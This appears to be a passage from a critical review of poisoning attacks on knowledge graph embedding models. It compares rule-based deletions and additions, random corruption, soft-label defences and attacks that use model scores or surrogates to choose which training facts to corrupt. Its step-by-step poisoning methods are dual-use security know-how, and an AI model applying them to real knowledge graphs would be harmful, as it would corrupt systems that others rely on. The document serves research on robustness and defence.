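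On WN18RR, the chosen deletions did clearly more harm than random ones. DistMult's Hits@10 fell from 52.94 to 44.94 after the chosen deletions and to 48.28 after random ones. Random deletions still lowered the score by 4.66 points, compared with 8 for the chosen deletions. For the five models that do not use rules, the drop in Hits@10 from random deletions was between 52 and 63 per cent of the drop from chosen ones.

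The advantage over random deletion is much smaller on FB15k-237, at less than one point of Hits@10 for TransE, ComplEx, R-GCN and CompGCN, and about one point for DistMult. Random deletions lowered the MRR of both graph neural networks more than the chosen deletions did. Zhao and colleagues report one value per setting and no spread across training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

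Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger drops on WN18RR to its sparseness. Memariani and colleagues report 2.3 triples per entity in WN18RR, compared with 21 in FB15k-237. Random deletions also lowered DistMult's Hits@10 more on WN18RR (4.66 points) than on FB15k-237 (1.87 points), which supports this explanation.

RNNLogic's accuracy fell most on both graphs, as expected, since the model predicts from the kind of rule under attack. Zhao and colleagues report in the text that its MRR on WN18RR fell by 20.97 per cent, but their table shows a fall from 46.44 to 32.88, which is 29 per cent. The 30.76 per cent decline they report for Hits@10 matches the table.

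On WN18RR, by contrast, NCRL's Hits@10 rose slightly after the attack and by more than two points after random deletions. Cheng and colleagues had already found on two small graphs that NCRL's accuracy changes little when random triples are missing. But the two groups' results differ even on the unedited graphs. Cheng and colleagues report a mean Hits@10 of 85.0 on WN18RR and 46.8 on FB15k-237, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 60.91 and 54.12. For MRR on WN18RR, Cheng and colleagues report 66 per cent and Zhao and colleagues 23.45. Repeated runs by Cheng and colleagues gave nearly identical results, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences. NCRL's results under attack may therefore not hold for the model as its developers tested it.

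Zhao and colleagues compare types of model by dividing each model's Hits@10 after the attack by its Hits@10 before it, then averaging the ratios for each type. They conclude that rule-based models are generally the most robust to deletions on WN18RR. At the 10 per cent budget, RNNLogic kept 69 per cent of its Hits@10 and NCRL kept all of it. Their average is 85 per cent, the same as for the three fact-based models and slightly above the 83 per cent for the graph neural networks. The rule-based average combines one of the worst results in the experiment with one of the best, so it is not representative of either model.

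### Additions compared with random additions

For additions, the random baseline replaces the head or tail of a training triple with a random entity. The budget is again 10 per cent.

| | Unedited | Random addition | Rule-based addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 29.36 / 48.20 | 24.82 / 44.30 | 24.77 / 42.25 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 25.42 / 40.40 | 25.70 / 40.89 | 23.90 / 38.26 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 27.04 / 43.04 | 27.62 / 43.71 | 25.87 / 41.27 |
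| FB15k-237, R-GCN | 27.73 / 42.68 | 25.52 / 39.79 | 25.44 / 40.34 |
| FB15k-237, CompGCN | 35.15 / 53.30 | 34.61 / 52.62 | 34.84 / 53.03 |
| FB15k-237, RNNLogic | 33.08 / 48.52 | 33.22 / 47.93 | 32.40 / 47.46 |
| FB15k-237, NCRL | 40.68 / 54.12 | 36.21 / 49.85 | 34.35 / 49.16 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 20.20 / 49.90 | 18.67 / 47.13 | 15.36 / 43.17 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 39.31 / 52.94 | 39.59 / 51.55 | 24.43 / 47.65 |
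| WN18RR, ComplEx | 44.86 / 55.82 | 44.01 / 54.48 | 33.32 / 52.41 |
| WN18RR, R-GCN | 37.45 / 42.49 | 35.89 / 41.80 | 37.59 / 42.69 |
| WN18RR, CompGCN | 46.39 / 53.80 | 44.41 / 51.61 | 45.77 / 52.86 |
| WN18RR, RNNLogic | 46.44 / 52.49 | 44.13 / 50.03 | 39.39 / 42.73 |
| WN18RR, NCRL | 23.45 / 60.91 | 21.40 / 53.00 | 18.57 / 43.65 |

The attack outperformed random edits most on MRR for DistMult on WN18RR, which it cut from 39.31 to 24.43, while random additions left it unchanged. Hits@10 fell by only about five points, so many correct answers must have lost first place but stayed in the top ten, much as they did when Bhardwaj and colleagues promoted decoys. ComplEx shows the same pattern.

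Zhao and colleagues conclude, mainly from Hits@10, that most models withstand additions better than deletions, with TransE as the exception. By MRR, however, additions harmed four of the seven models on WN18RR more than deletions did: TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and NCRL.

The attack had little effect on the graph neural networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these networks learn more robust representations. But random additions lowered the networks' Hits@10 more than the attack's additions did on both graphs, so general robustness cannot be the whole explanation. The false rules may mostly link entities that already have similar neighbours, which would barely change an average over neighbours, while random additions link unrelated entities.

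The paper describes rule-based models as resistant to additions in its list of contributions, but as sensitive in its conclusion. In the table, their sensitivity varies by graph. RNNLogic lost 19 per cent of its Hits@10 on WN18RR but only 2 per cent on FB15k-237, while NCRL lost 28 and 9 per cent.

To see how the additions work, Zhao and colleagues compared the rules that NCRL learns before and after the attack. In FB15k-237, the attack disrupted the rules for predicting a person's profession, and Hits@10 for that relation fell sharply. They also examined TransE's relation vectors. Relations from the same domain, such as film or music, have similar vectors on the unedited graph and after deletions, but the vectors are much less similar after additions. This could explain why additions hurt TransE more than deletions did on FB15k-237. However, random additions lowered its MRR almost as much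 as the chosen ones (to 24.82 and 24.77, respectively), so part of the damage probably has nothing to do with rules.

As the attack budget grows, R-GCN loses accuracy sharply under deletions but withstands additions better than any other model. RNNLogic loses accuracy on WN18RR after a small share of additions, and further additions make little difference.

### How much the rules contribute

Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with rules from RNNLogic instead of NCRL. For TransE on WN18RR, deletions based on RNNLogic's rules left Hits@10 at 46.90, compared with 42.39 for NCRL's rules and 45.20 for random deletions, so the attack with RNNLogic did less damage than random deletions. On FB15k-237, RNNLogic's rules did more damage to TransE than NCRL's (42.76, compared with 44.76).

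The results for NCRL as a victim depend even more on which program supplies the attacker's rules. On FB15k-237, deletions based on NCRL's own rules lowered its Hits@10 from 54.12 to 48.43, while deletions based on RNNLogic's rules raised it to 56.11. The harm to NCRL in the deletion table may therefore come largely from the attacker's use of NCRL's own rules.

These results support an objection by Memariani and colleagues, who argue that the attack works only as well as a fairly small set of rules can capture the graph. They did not test this themselves.

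The method for corrupting rules matters just as much. When Zhao and colleagues replaced relations at random instead of by correlation, additions left TransE's Hits@10 at 46.11 on FB15k-237 and 48.40 on WN18RR, compared with 42.25 and 43.17 with the correlation. The paper prints the difference on WN18RR as 8.70 points, but it is 5.23. On both datasets, the rules corrupted at random did less harm than random triples. For DistMult on WN18RR, random replacement left the MRR at 39.85, so the fall to 24.43 also depends on the correlation.

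On WN18RR, rules with three relations in the body did less damage to TransE and DistMult than rules with two. Zhao and colleagues infer from this that two-step patterns are the most common in knowledge graphs, a broad conclusion to draw from a graph with 11 relations.

The attack was partly meant to reveal which regularities of a graph matter. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues object that untargeted attacks measure a global decline and give limited insight into what makes a training triple influential. The rule-based attack is more informative than most because each deletion follows from a readable rule. But Zhao and colleagues measured the joint effect of thousands of deletions, so their results do not show how much any single rule or triple contributed.

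### Targeted attacks without their targets

Zhao and colleagues had no earlier untargeted attack to compare with, so they adapted three targeted ones. Two of these, which they call CosAttack and GradAttack, come from Bhardwaj and colleagues and compare the vectors and gradients of triples, respectively. The third, ComAttack, comes from the 2021 paper on inference patterns and adds facts that fit a composition pattern. Because the test facts are hidden, the adapted attacks target random training facts. Because the model is hidden too, they compute their edits from TransE, whichever model is the victim.

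On WN18RR, the adapted deletions did less harm than random ones to every model except NCRL. For DistMult, Hits@10 was 50.64 after CosAttack and 50.00 after GradAttack, compared with 48.28 after random deletions. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that targeted attacks have obvious limitations.

The result is better evidence about the adaptation, which removed most of what made the original attacks work:

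- **The targets are in the training graph.** Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked missing facts, which the model could predict only from other facts. A training fact normally stays in the graph, and the retrained model learns it directly. Deleting the most similar fact then removes evidence that the model hardly needs, which may be why these deletions did less harm than random ones.
- **The vectors come from another model.** The original attacker read the victim's own vectors. Here, six of the seven victims are not TransE.
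- **The test facts are not the targets.** Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the damage on the facts they attacked, while Zhao and colleagues measured it on the whole test set.

CosAttack's weak showing is therefore compatible with the large effect that instance similarity had on DistMult's targets in 2021.

An attacker could build a stronger adaptation by setting aside some training facts, training a surrogate on the rest and targeting the facts that the surrogate predicts well. Zhao and colleagues could also have included the attack by Betz and colleagues, which would have needed only substitute targets.

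Among the attacks that add triples, the adapted CosAttack did more harm to Hits@10 than random additions in 11 of 14 comparisons. The rule-based attack did the most harm in eight of them and tied for the most in another. ComAttack was less reliable and raised RNNLogic's Hits@10 on FB15k-237 from 48.52 to 51.67. Attacks using composition patterns had also backfired against TransE on WN18RR in 2021.

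### The untargeted attack on highly ranked facts

Zhao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, measuring how much their untargeted attack harmed the kind of facts that targeted attacks usually aim at, which here were the test facts that TransE ranks tenth or better. They compared it with ComAttack, using the same number of edits. The table shows MRR before the slash and Hits@1 after it, as percentages.

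| | Unedited | ComAttack | Rule-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 51.59 / 36.74 | 49.31 / 33.41 | 47.10 / 32.44 |
| WN18RR | 41.51 / 2.45 | 39.68 / 0.58 | 37.01 / 0.37 |

The rule-based attack did more harm than ComAttack on both graphs, so its damage is not confined to facts that TransE already predicted badly. The results are weaker evidence that it can replace a targeted attack. ComAttack is a weak baseline, since composition was the least effective pattern against TransE in the 2021 experiments. The test also omits random additions, which had been almost as harmful to TransE's overall MRR on FB15k-237.

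This test also covers far more facts than an attacker would typically target. TransE's Hits@10 is 48 per cent on FB15k-237 and 50 per cent on WN18RR, so about half of all test queries have a correct answer in the top ten. An attack that lowers overall accuracy will almost certainly lower the average over such a large group, regardless of its effect on any single fact.

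## Untargeted damage to the graph, the labels and the parameters

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, random deletions often did much of the harm that chosen ones did. Kapoor and colleagues study random damage itself. They corrupt the training graph, the labels that mark which triples are true, and the learned vectors. The labels and vectors exist only inside the training program.

### Three kinds of damage and the access they need

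Each training example pairs a head with a relation and has one label per entity. For (Einstein, bornIn), the label for Ulm is 1. Each perturbation changes a randomly chosen share k of the examples.

Graph perturbation flips a coin to decide whether to replace the head or the relation with a random one, and leaves the labels unchanged. If the correct tail is Ulm, (Einstein, bornIn) might become (Laplace, bornIn), so that the model learns that Laplace was born in Ulm, or (Einstein, capitalOf), so that it learns that Einstein is the capital of Ulm. If an example has several correct tails, they all move to the new pair.

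Label perturbation keeps the pair and inverts every label. For example, the model learns to predict every entity in the graph except Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

Parameter perturbation adds a vector q of random numbers to the vector of the head or the relation before each pass through the training data:

(h, r) → (h + q, r) or (h, r + q)

The numbers come from a uniform distribution. Kapoor and colleagues do not give its range, so it is unclear how large the noise is compared with the vectors.

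Anyone who can edit a public graph can replace heads and relations in it, but the formal definition makes the replacements in each mini-batch, the group of 1,024 examples from which the model computes one update. If the program draws new examples to corrupt in every pass, the attacker must control the training program. The attack would also do less damage than a permanent edit would, because at k = 1 per cent a given example would be wrong in about one of 100 passes. Elsewhere in the preprint, Kapoor and colleagues describe choosing triples from the graph itself, which would fit a permanent edit better.

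Perturbing the labels or the parameters requires more access than perturbing the graph. To invert one label vector by editing WN18RR, an attacker would have to add over 40,000 triples, so in practice the attacker has to reach the labels inside the program. Adding noise to the parameters requires write access to the model while it trains, whereas white-box attackers only read the vectors. An attacker with write access would have little reason to make small random changes, because overwriting all the vectors could do more harm.

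In their paper on confidence scores, Memariani and colleagues class this work as black-box poisoning, a description that fits graph perturbation at most.

### Five models on five graphs

Kapoor and colleagues tested DistMult, ComplEx, QMult, Keci and MuRE. QMult and Keci extend the multiplicative approach of DistMult and ComplEx to other number systems, while MuRE scores triples by distance, as TransE does. Every entity and relation had a vector of 32 real numbers. They set k to 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 per cent, with five runs at each level.

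Besides WN18RR and FB15k-237, Kapoor and colleagues used NELL-995-h100, a set of facts that a program extracted from web pages. They also used two very small graphs, UMLS (medical concepts) and KINSHIP (family relationships in an Aboriginal Australian community). They show MRR only in charts, so the table gives the levels at which they saw it fall.

| | Entities | Training triples | Graph perturbation | Label perturbation | Parameter perturbation |
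|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 135 | 5,216 | clear fall at 32% and 64% | steep fall at higher levels | fall from 1 or 2% |
| KINSHIP | 104 | 8,544 | clear fall at 32% and 64% | steep fall at higher levels | fall from 1 or 2% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 22,411 | 50,314 | little or no effect | close to 0 at 0.1% | fall from 16% |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 86,835 | fall begins before 32% | close to 0 at 0.1% | fall from 16% |
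| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 272,115 | fall from 8% for MuRE and Keci | close to 0 at 0.1% | fall from 16% |

The level of 0.1 per cent is not among those listed for the experiment, so it presumably comes from an additional run.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that label perturbation has a strong effect, parameter perturbation a moderate one and graph perturbation a weak one, but this order did not hold in every case. On UMLS and KINSHIP, low levels of parameter noise did more harm than the same levels of label inversion. On FB15k-237, the performance of two models began to decline at a lower level of graph perturbation than of parameter noise.

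Small amounts of graph perturbation sometimes improved a model. DistMult improved on UMLS, and every model except MuRE improved on NELL-995-h100. Kapoor and colleagues explain this as regularisation, in which a little noise keeps a model from memorising its training data. They used the same learning rate and number of training passes throughout, so some models may have been overfitting even on the unperturbed graph. The same noise might not help a model tuned for the graph.

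### Why inverted labels did the most harm

Inverting the same percentage of label vectors can add very different amounts of false information to different graphs. Inverting one vector in UMLS adds at most 134 false triples to a graph of 5,216. In WN18RR, it can add as many as 40,942 to a graph of 86,835. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that inverting 0.1 per cent of the vectors in WN18RR adds 3.5 million false triples, or about 40 for every true one. This estimate is somewhat too high because it counts one vector per triple, whereas triples with the same head and relation share a vector. Even so, with this many false triples, the models unsurprisingly learned almost nothing.

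Even at 64 per cent, graph perturbation corrupts only about 56,000 triples in WN18RR, whereas inverting just two label vectors produces about 82,000 false labels. Because these amounts differ, the experiment cannot show whether a model is more sensitive to a false label than to a false triple.

In this training scheme, flipping a label is often equivalent to editing the graph. For example, changing the label for (Einstein, bornIn) at Paris from 0 to 1 has the same effect as adding (Einstein, bornIn, Paris) to the graph. A fairer comparison would flip single labels and count each flip against the same budget as graph edits. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that label-flipping attacks from other areas of machine learning cannot simply be applied to KGE models, and leave a better version to future work.

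They explain the parameter results more tentatively, suggesting that vectors learned from a large graph spread over a wider space, so more noise is needed to disrupt them. They did not measure this spread. The noise might also have been larger relative to the vectors on the small graphs, which would produce the same pattern.

### Whether random damage is an attack

In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues adopted the name "non-targeted attacks" in place of "non-adversarial attacks". The new name is accurate, since these attacks target no particular fact, but it puts random corruption in the same category as the rule-based attack of Zhao and colleagues.

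The argument for calling random edits an attack is that the person making them intends harm, as when someone fills a government chatbot's knowledge graph with random nonsense. Random edits also meet the formal conditions for an untargeted attack, because they stay within a budget and do not depend on the test facts.

However, the attacker in the formal problem tries to make accuracy as low as possible, and random edits are not chosen with that aim. A faulty program for extracting facts from text could make the same edits, so the experiment would give the same result without an attacker. It is best understood as measuring robustness to noise and what the least capable untargeted attacker could achieve. Other studies use random edits only as a baseline.

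Researchers from the same group have differed on what counts as an attack. In the paper on confidence scores, Memariani and colleagues list the work of Kapoor and colleagues among the untargeted attacks, and say that choosing triples at random makes it less effective. But they describe their own earlier study of random noise, which has "attacks" in its title, as research on robustness that does not propose an attack.

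### Soft labels as a defence

That earlier study is *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, which Memariani and colleagues presented at ISWC, a semantic web conference, in 2025. They asked whether training with soft labels instead of hard ones makes a model more robust to false training triples. A hard label is exactly 1 or 0, while a soft label lies in between, such as 0.95 for a stored triple and 0.05 for any other.

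With hard labels, the usual loss for a label y and a predicted probability p is binary cross-entropy:

ℓ = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the triple's score is p − y. If y is 1, the derivative reaches 0 only when p is 1, so training keeps raising the score of every stored triple, true or false. If y is 0.95, training stops raising the score once p reaches 0.95.

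In an example from Memariani and colleagues, a model has to complete (Titan, orbits, ?). It gives Jupiter a probability of 0.94 and Saturn, the correct answer, 0.83. Suppose the false triple about Jupiter is in the training graph and the true one about Saturn is missing. With hard labels, the derivative is −0.06 for Jupiter and 0.83 for Saturn, so training raises Jupiter's score slightly and lowers Saturn's a lot. With soft labels, the derivatives are −0.01 and 0.78. The false triple then has almost no effect on the vectors, so other facts about Titan have more influence over them.

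But the soft label does not correct the ranking by itself. Nothing in the loss indicates which stored triples are false, so it weakens the influence of true and false ones alike.

Memariani and colleagues compared binary cross-entropy with seven losses based on soft labels:

- **Label smoothing** uses the same soft values throughout training, as in the example above.
- **Label relaxation** accepts a range of values for each label. A prediction inside the range incurs no loss.
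- **Bayesian versions** of both search for the best amount of softening in 50 training runs for each combination of model and graph.
- **Adaptive versions** adjust the amount during training. Two of the three track how the distance between the predictions and the labels changes. They soften the labels more when the model seems to be growing overconfident and less when it seems to be generalising well.

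### Gains in 41 of 48 groups

Memariani and colleagues ran 8,760 experiments using the five graphs and five models from the earlier study, plus RotatE, a model that treats a relation as a rotation. They applied random noise to between 0 and 64 per cent of the data.

They divided the results into 48 groups and found that soft labels gave a significantly higher MRR than hard labels in 41 of them. They describe the groups as eight noise levels across five graphs, which would make 40. Each group probably combines the results for one model at one noise level on all five graphs, since six models at eight noise levels would make 48.

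With seven soft-label losses in each group, some would appear significantly better by chance. If the comparisons were independent, at least one loss would do so in about 30 per cent of groups, or 14 of the 48, at the 5 per cent level used here. The count of 41 is far higher, so the benefit is very likely real.

The count does not show how large the benefit is or how much it depends on noise. One of the eight levels has no noise, and soft labels are commonly used to reduce overfitting on clean data too. The results would show that soft labels protect against corruption only if their advantage over hard labels grew as the noise increased.

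In the remaining seven groups, soft labels brought no significant gain. Label smoothing, its Bayesian version, two adaptive forms of smoothing and Bayesian label relaxation were each the best loss in some groups, but label relaxation with a fixed range was best in none. The operator of a real knowledge graph has to choose a loss before training, usually without knowing how much of the graph is false, so the result for any single loss is more relevant to them than the total of 41. Memariani and colleagues recommend the adaptive versions, which they found worked better than the Bayesian search and needed less computation.

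Soft labels are also unlikely to help against some of the other damage described here. If an intruder inverts Einstein's label vector, smoothing still gives every wrong birthplace a label of 0.95. If an attacker deletes a true triple, smoothing raises its label from 0 to 0.05, but it does the same for every false candidate for that query, so the deleted triple gains no advantage over them.

Memariani and colleagues tested only random noise. They propose testing more structured errors in future work, such as the systematic mistakes of programs that extract facts from text. Deliberate edits are also structured, and soft labels could be more or less useful against them than against random noise.

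### A claim of adversarial robustness from random edits

In *Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?*, Chakraborty, Dahal and colleagues (2025) propose RelatE, a KGE model that splits each vector into a direction part and a magnitude part. They tested its robustness by adding random triples to the training graph or removing true ones. They also reversed relations, swapped them for random ones, and inserted false triples whose entities were of a plausible type.

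Across the five changes, Hits@10 fell by an average of 19.1 per cent for RelatE, 24.0 per cent for RotatE and 32.8 per cent for TransE. RelatE lost 21 per cent of its MRR when Chakraborty and colleagues removed triples, and TransE lost 61 per cent when they added random triples.

The RelatE paper concludes that RelatE achieves "a significant advance in adversarial robustness", but none of the five tests used edits chosen for the harm they would do. The false triples of plausible type come closest to a deliberate attack because a simple type check would miss them.

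The number of edits is also missing. When Zhao and colleagues added random triples equal to 10 per cent of the training graph, TransE lost 15 per cent of its MRR on FB15k-237 and 8 per cent on WN18RR. A loss of 61 per cent suggests either far more edits or a very different set-up. The results support the narrower claim that RelatE tolerated these random changes better than two older models did.

### What random edits can show about a deliberate attacker

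A test with random edits estimates the average drop in accuracy, Δm, over all the sets of edits that a budget allows. A deliberate attacker looks for the set with the largest drop, which is at least as large as the average. An attacker with the same access can therefore ruin any model that random edits ruin, and a few well-chosen edits may do a great deal of harm even when random edits do little.

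Suppose a graph has 1,000 triples. Deleting any of ten important triples lowers MRR by 0.01, and deleting any other triple changes nothing. Ten random deletions remove 0.1 important triples on average, for an expected loss of 0.001. An attacker who can identify the important triples can lower MRR by 0.1 with ten deletions, a hundred times as much.

Random edits can also be misleading about which of two models is more robust. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on FB15k-237, randomly deleting 10 per cent of the triples reduced MRR by similar amounts for the graph neural network CompGCN (13 per cent) and the rule-based RNNLogic (12 per cent). The deletions chosen with rules reduced CompGCN's MRR by 10 per cent and RNNLogic's by 24 per cent.

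Random deletions harmed CompGCN more than chosen ones did, so the rule-based attack did not find the most harmful set of deletions for that model. Testing with a weak attack can underestimate the danger, just as testing with random edits can. Memariani and colleagues later tried to find more harmful sets by using the model's own scores to choose edits.

A guarantee would have to cover the worst case without requiring a search for it. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* introduces such a measure, a certified radius within which a model's predictions stay the same. The radius covers all perturbations up to that size, whether random or adversarial, but only those of the type it was computed for.

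## Attacks on overall accuracy guided by the model's scores, 2026

An untargeted attacker cannot use the hidden test facts to find edits that do more harm than random ones. But a KGE model gives every training fact a plausibility score, and these scores might indicate which facts the model depends on. Memariani and colleagues tested this idea in two papers from 2026. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, they sort the training facts by score and corrupt facts from one part of the list. In *Mind The Margins*, they compare each fact's score with the scores of its competitors before deleting or adding facts.

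### Choosing facts by their scores

In the first paper, Memariani and colleagues assume an attacker who can only get scores from the victim model, through a prediction interface. This is more access than the rule-based attack of 2024 needs, so an untargeted attack can still rely on access to the model.

The attack has four steps:

1. Obtain a score for every training triple.
2. Sort the triples from lowest to highest score and divide the list into ten equal groups, Q1 to Q10.
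3. Choose one group and draw triples from it at random until the budget runs out.
4. In each of these triples, replace the head, the relation or the tail with a random one from the same graph.

Each edit deletes a true triple and adds one that is probably false. For example, an edit might replace (James Cameron, direct, Titanic) with (James Cameron, direct, Kapuskasing). On FB15k-237, a budget of 2 per cent means about 5,400 such replacements, all from one group of about 27,200 triples.

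The attacker needs only the order of the scores, so the interface could return probabilities instead of raw scores. A ranked list of answers without scores would not be enough, because the attacker has to compare triples from different queries.

Memariani and colleagues trained a surrogate model for 100 epochs and used its scores instead of querying the victim model for them. They do not name the surrogate's type. If it differed from the victim's type, the attack worked without any access to the victim.

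### Random replacement and the most harmful group

Memariani and colleagues attacked eight models on the five graphs from the earlier study of random damage: KINSHIP, UMLS, FB15k-237, NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR. The models were DistMult, ComplEx, QMult, Keci, RotatE, MuRE, TransH and DualE. TransH projects entities onto a plane for each relation before it adds the relation vector. In DualE, each relation combines a rotation with a shift.

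The budgets were 2, 4 and 6 per cent of the training triples, with six random seeds for every setting. The paper reports 9,792 experiments, but the design it describes comes to only 8,160. A sixth graph would bring the count to exactly 9,792, so the total may include one that the paper leaves out.

For the baseline, they replaced random triples from the whole graph, as Kapoor and colleagues had done, but discarded any replacement already in the graph. The table shows the percentage fall in MRR at the 6 per cent budget. The random baseline is before the slash, and the most harmful of the ten groups is after it.

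| | TransH | DistMult | ComplEx | DualE | QMult | Keci | RotatE | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 5.9 / 20.6 | 8.4 / 13.3 | 9.8 / 12.5 | 11.1 / 13.1 | 10.1 / 14.1 | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6.5 / 8.5 | 9.3 / 11.8 |
| UMLS | 9.1 / 12.4 | 14.7 / 16.5 | 14.9 / 16.9 | 15.9 / 19.0 | 15.3 / 18.6 | 13.1 / 16.0 | 10.1 / 6.3 | 15.1 / 18.0 |
| FB15k-237 | 4.4 / 6.3 | 8.2 / 12.4 | 6.6 / 11.8 | 5.5 / 8.8 | 5.1 / 7.7 | 9.3 / 11.8 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 7.0 / 9.9 |
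| NELL-995-h100 | 11.5 / 15.0 | 2.9 / 11.9 | 6.3 / 13.9 | 4.3 / 11.7 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 7.0 / 13.5 | 5.2 / 9.0 | 9.6 / 9.3 |
| WN18RR | 10.2 / 13.8 | 12.2 / 13.5 | 17.2 / 25.8 | 30.9 / 44.5 | 11.1 / 13.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 | 6.9 / 14.6 | 13.5 / 16.5 |

Across the 40 cells, the most harmful group lowered MRR by an average of 14 per cent and random replacement by 10 per cent. The largest fall was 44.5 per cent, for DualE on WN18RR, but random replacement alone lowered that model's MRR by 30.9 per cent. DualE's results also vary a good deal. On the same graph, the attack lowered its MRR by 37.7 per cent with a 2 per cent budget and by 32.4 per cent with twice as many edits.

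The comparison favours the attack because the second figure in each cell is the largest of ten averages, while the first is a single average. Even if the scores were useless, at least one of the ten groups would usually do more damage than the random baseline by chance. If all eleven options were equally harmful, the baseline would do the most damage in one in eleven combinations of graph, model and budget, or about 11 of the 120. It did so in 5, which is only weak evidence that the scores help.

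Significance tests that compare each group with the baseline across matching seeds give better evidence. With 1,200 comparisons at the 5 per cent level, dozens would look significant by chance, but these would be spread evenly over the ten groups. On the three denser graphs (KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237), the significant falls in accuracy cluster in the upper groups and rarely occur in the lower half. On NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, they shift towards the lower groups, though less consistently.

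Memariani and colleagues chose the most harmful group after measuring every group on the test facts. A real attacker would need to know the group beforehand. The attacker could set aside part of the public graph as a private test set and try each group on the surrogate, which would take about ten more training runs. On a dense graph, the attacker might be able to skip this step by choosing a group from Q7 to Q9.

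### Why the highest scores are not the best targets

A high score shows that a fact fits the model's vectors well, but not that the vectors depend on it. Memariani and colleagues suggest that facts in the lowest groups matter little because the model has barely learned them. Facts in Q10 fit well partly because many other facts support the same conclusion, so the model can do without any one of them. Facts somewhat below the top have shaped the vectors but have fewer substitutes.

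In a sparse graph, a low-scoring fact may be one of the few facts about its entity. Corrupting it then removes much of what the model could learn about that entity, which would explain the shift towards the lower groups. Memariani and colleagues did not measure how much support each fact has elsewhere in the graph and leave that analysis to later work.

### The separation margin

Sorting all training facts by score assumes that a score of 8 means the same for a birthplace as for a film. In *Mind The Margins*, due to appear at the conference CIKM in November 2026, Memariani and colleagues reject this assumption, because each relation has its own distribution of scores. They compare a fact only with other possible answers to the same query. The separation margin of a training triple is

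Sep(h, r, t) = f(h, r, t) − b(h, r)

where b(h, r) is the 99th percentile of the scores of all competing tails, meaning every entity e for which (h, r, e) is absent from the training graph.

Suppose a graph has 1,003 entities and its training facts list three films directed by James Cameron. The query (James Cameron, direct, ?) then has 1,000 competing tails. If ten of them score above 4 and the next one scores exactly 4, the boundary b is 4. Suppose also that the model gives high scores to many places for the query (James Cameron, bornIn, ?), so the boundary there is 9.

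| Training fact | Score | Boundary | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (James Cameron, direct, Titanic) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| (James Cameron, direct, Avatar) | 4.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| (James Cameron, direct, Piranha II) | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| (James Cameron, bornIn, Kapuskasing) | 8 | 9 | −1 |

The birthplace has the highest score of the four facts but only the third-highest margin. An attacker who sorts by score would treat it as the fact the model has learned best, although the model gives at least ten other places a higher score.

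A positive margin does not guarantee a good rank, and the rank at a margin of 0 differs considerably between graphs. A fact just above the boundary can still have 1 per cent of its competitors ahead of it. That is about 145 entities on FB15k-237 and 409 on WN18RR. On Nations, a graph about political relations with only 14 entities, the boundary is close to the strongest competitor's score.

Subtracting the boundary also corrects for queries whose scores are all high, but not for queries whose scores are widely spread. Sorting all training facts by margin in a single list tends to put facts from those widely spread queries at the two ends. The margin also doesn't account for competing heads.

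### Five regions for deletions and additions

Memariani and colleagues sort the training facts by margin and compare five ways of choosing which to delete. "Lowest" deletes the facts with the smallest margins and "Highest" those with the largest, until the budget runs out. "Low-Mid", "Mid" and "Mid-High" delete evenly spaced facts from the 20th to 40th, 40th to 60th, and 60th to 80th percentiles.

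These regions depend only on a fact's position in the list, so the Mid region may contain facts well above the boundary in one model and facts below it in another. RotatE's average margin is negative on six of the seven graphs, including −1.65 on FB15k-237, where DistMult's is 7.39. Memariani and colleagues attribute this to RotatE's scoring function rather than weaker learning. A different scale can shrink margins but cannot turn a positive one negative, so RotatE does rank some of its own training facts below 1 per cent of their competitors.

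For an addition, the attacker draws a random training fact, keeps its head and relation, and replaces its tail with a competing tail. The competitor comes from one of five regions, this time regions of the scores for that one query. For (James Cameron, direct, ?), "Highest" adds the competitor with the best score, which might be Aliens, a film he directed that is missing from the training graph. "Lowest" adds the one with the worst score, which might be Carbohydrate. The attacker checks that the new triple is absent from the training graph but not whether it is true.

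If the victim's scores are hidden, the attacker trains several surrogates. Their margins are on different scales, so the attacker converts each surrogate's margins to percentile ranks and averages each fact's ranks across surrogates. The attacker sorts the facts by this average and uses the same five regions. For additions, the attacker pools the candidates that the surrogates propose and ranks the pool in the same way.

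### The effect of deletions

The study uses the five graphs from the first paper, plus Nations and CoDEx-S, a small subset of Wikidata. Its six models are DistMult, ComplEx, Keci, MuRE, TransH and RotatE, and its budgets are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent. For each combination of graph, model and budget, Memariani and colleagues tried six strategies (the five regions and a random baseline), once with deletions and once with additions, which makes 2,520 configurations. They count another 2,520 for selection by surrogates and 42 models trained on unedited graphs, for a total of 5,082.

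The table gives the largest percentage fall in MRR after deleting 10 per cent of the training facts. The figure before the slash is for facts chosen using the victim model's own scores, and the figure after it is for facts chosen using surrogate models.

| | DistMult | ComplEx | Keci | MuRE | TransH | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 10.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 16.4 | 14.1 / 14.1 | 10.5 / 14.7 | 11.1 / 9.4 | 10.0 / 10.5 |
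| KINSHIP | 12.8 / 15.2 | 19.6 / 18.7 | 17.9 / 19.3 | 15.8 / 17.7 | 14.6 / 10.3 | 13.3 / 10.4 |
| UMLS | 24.7 / 24.7 | 23.5 / 21.8 | 23.6 / 23.6 | 23.6 / 22.4 | 23.3 / 22.9 | 18.6 / 19.0 |
| FB15k-237 | 17.1 / 22.4 | 11.2 / 17.6 | 60.9 / 60.9 | 14.0 / 9.9 | 7.1 / 11.9 | 18.0 / 13.1 |
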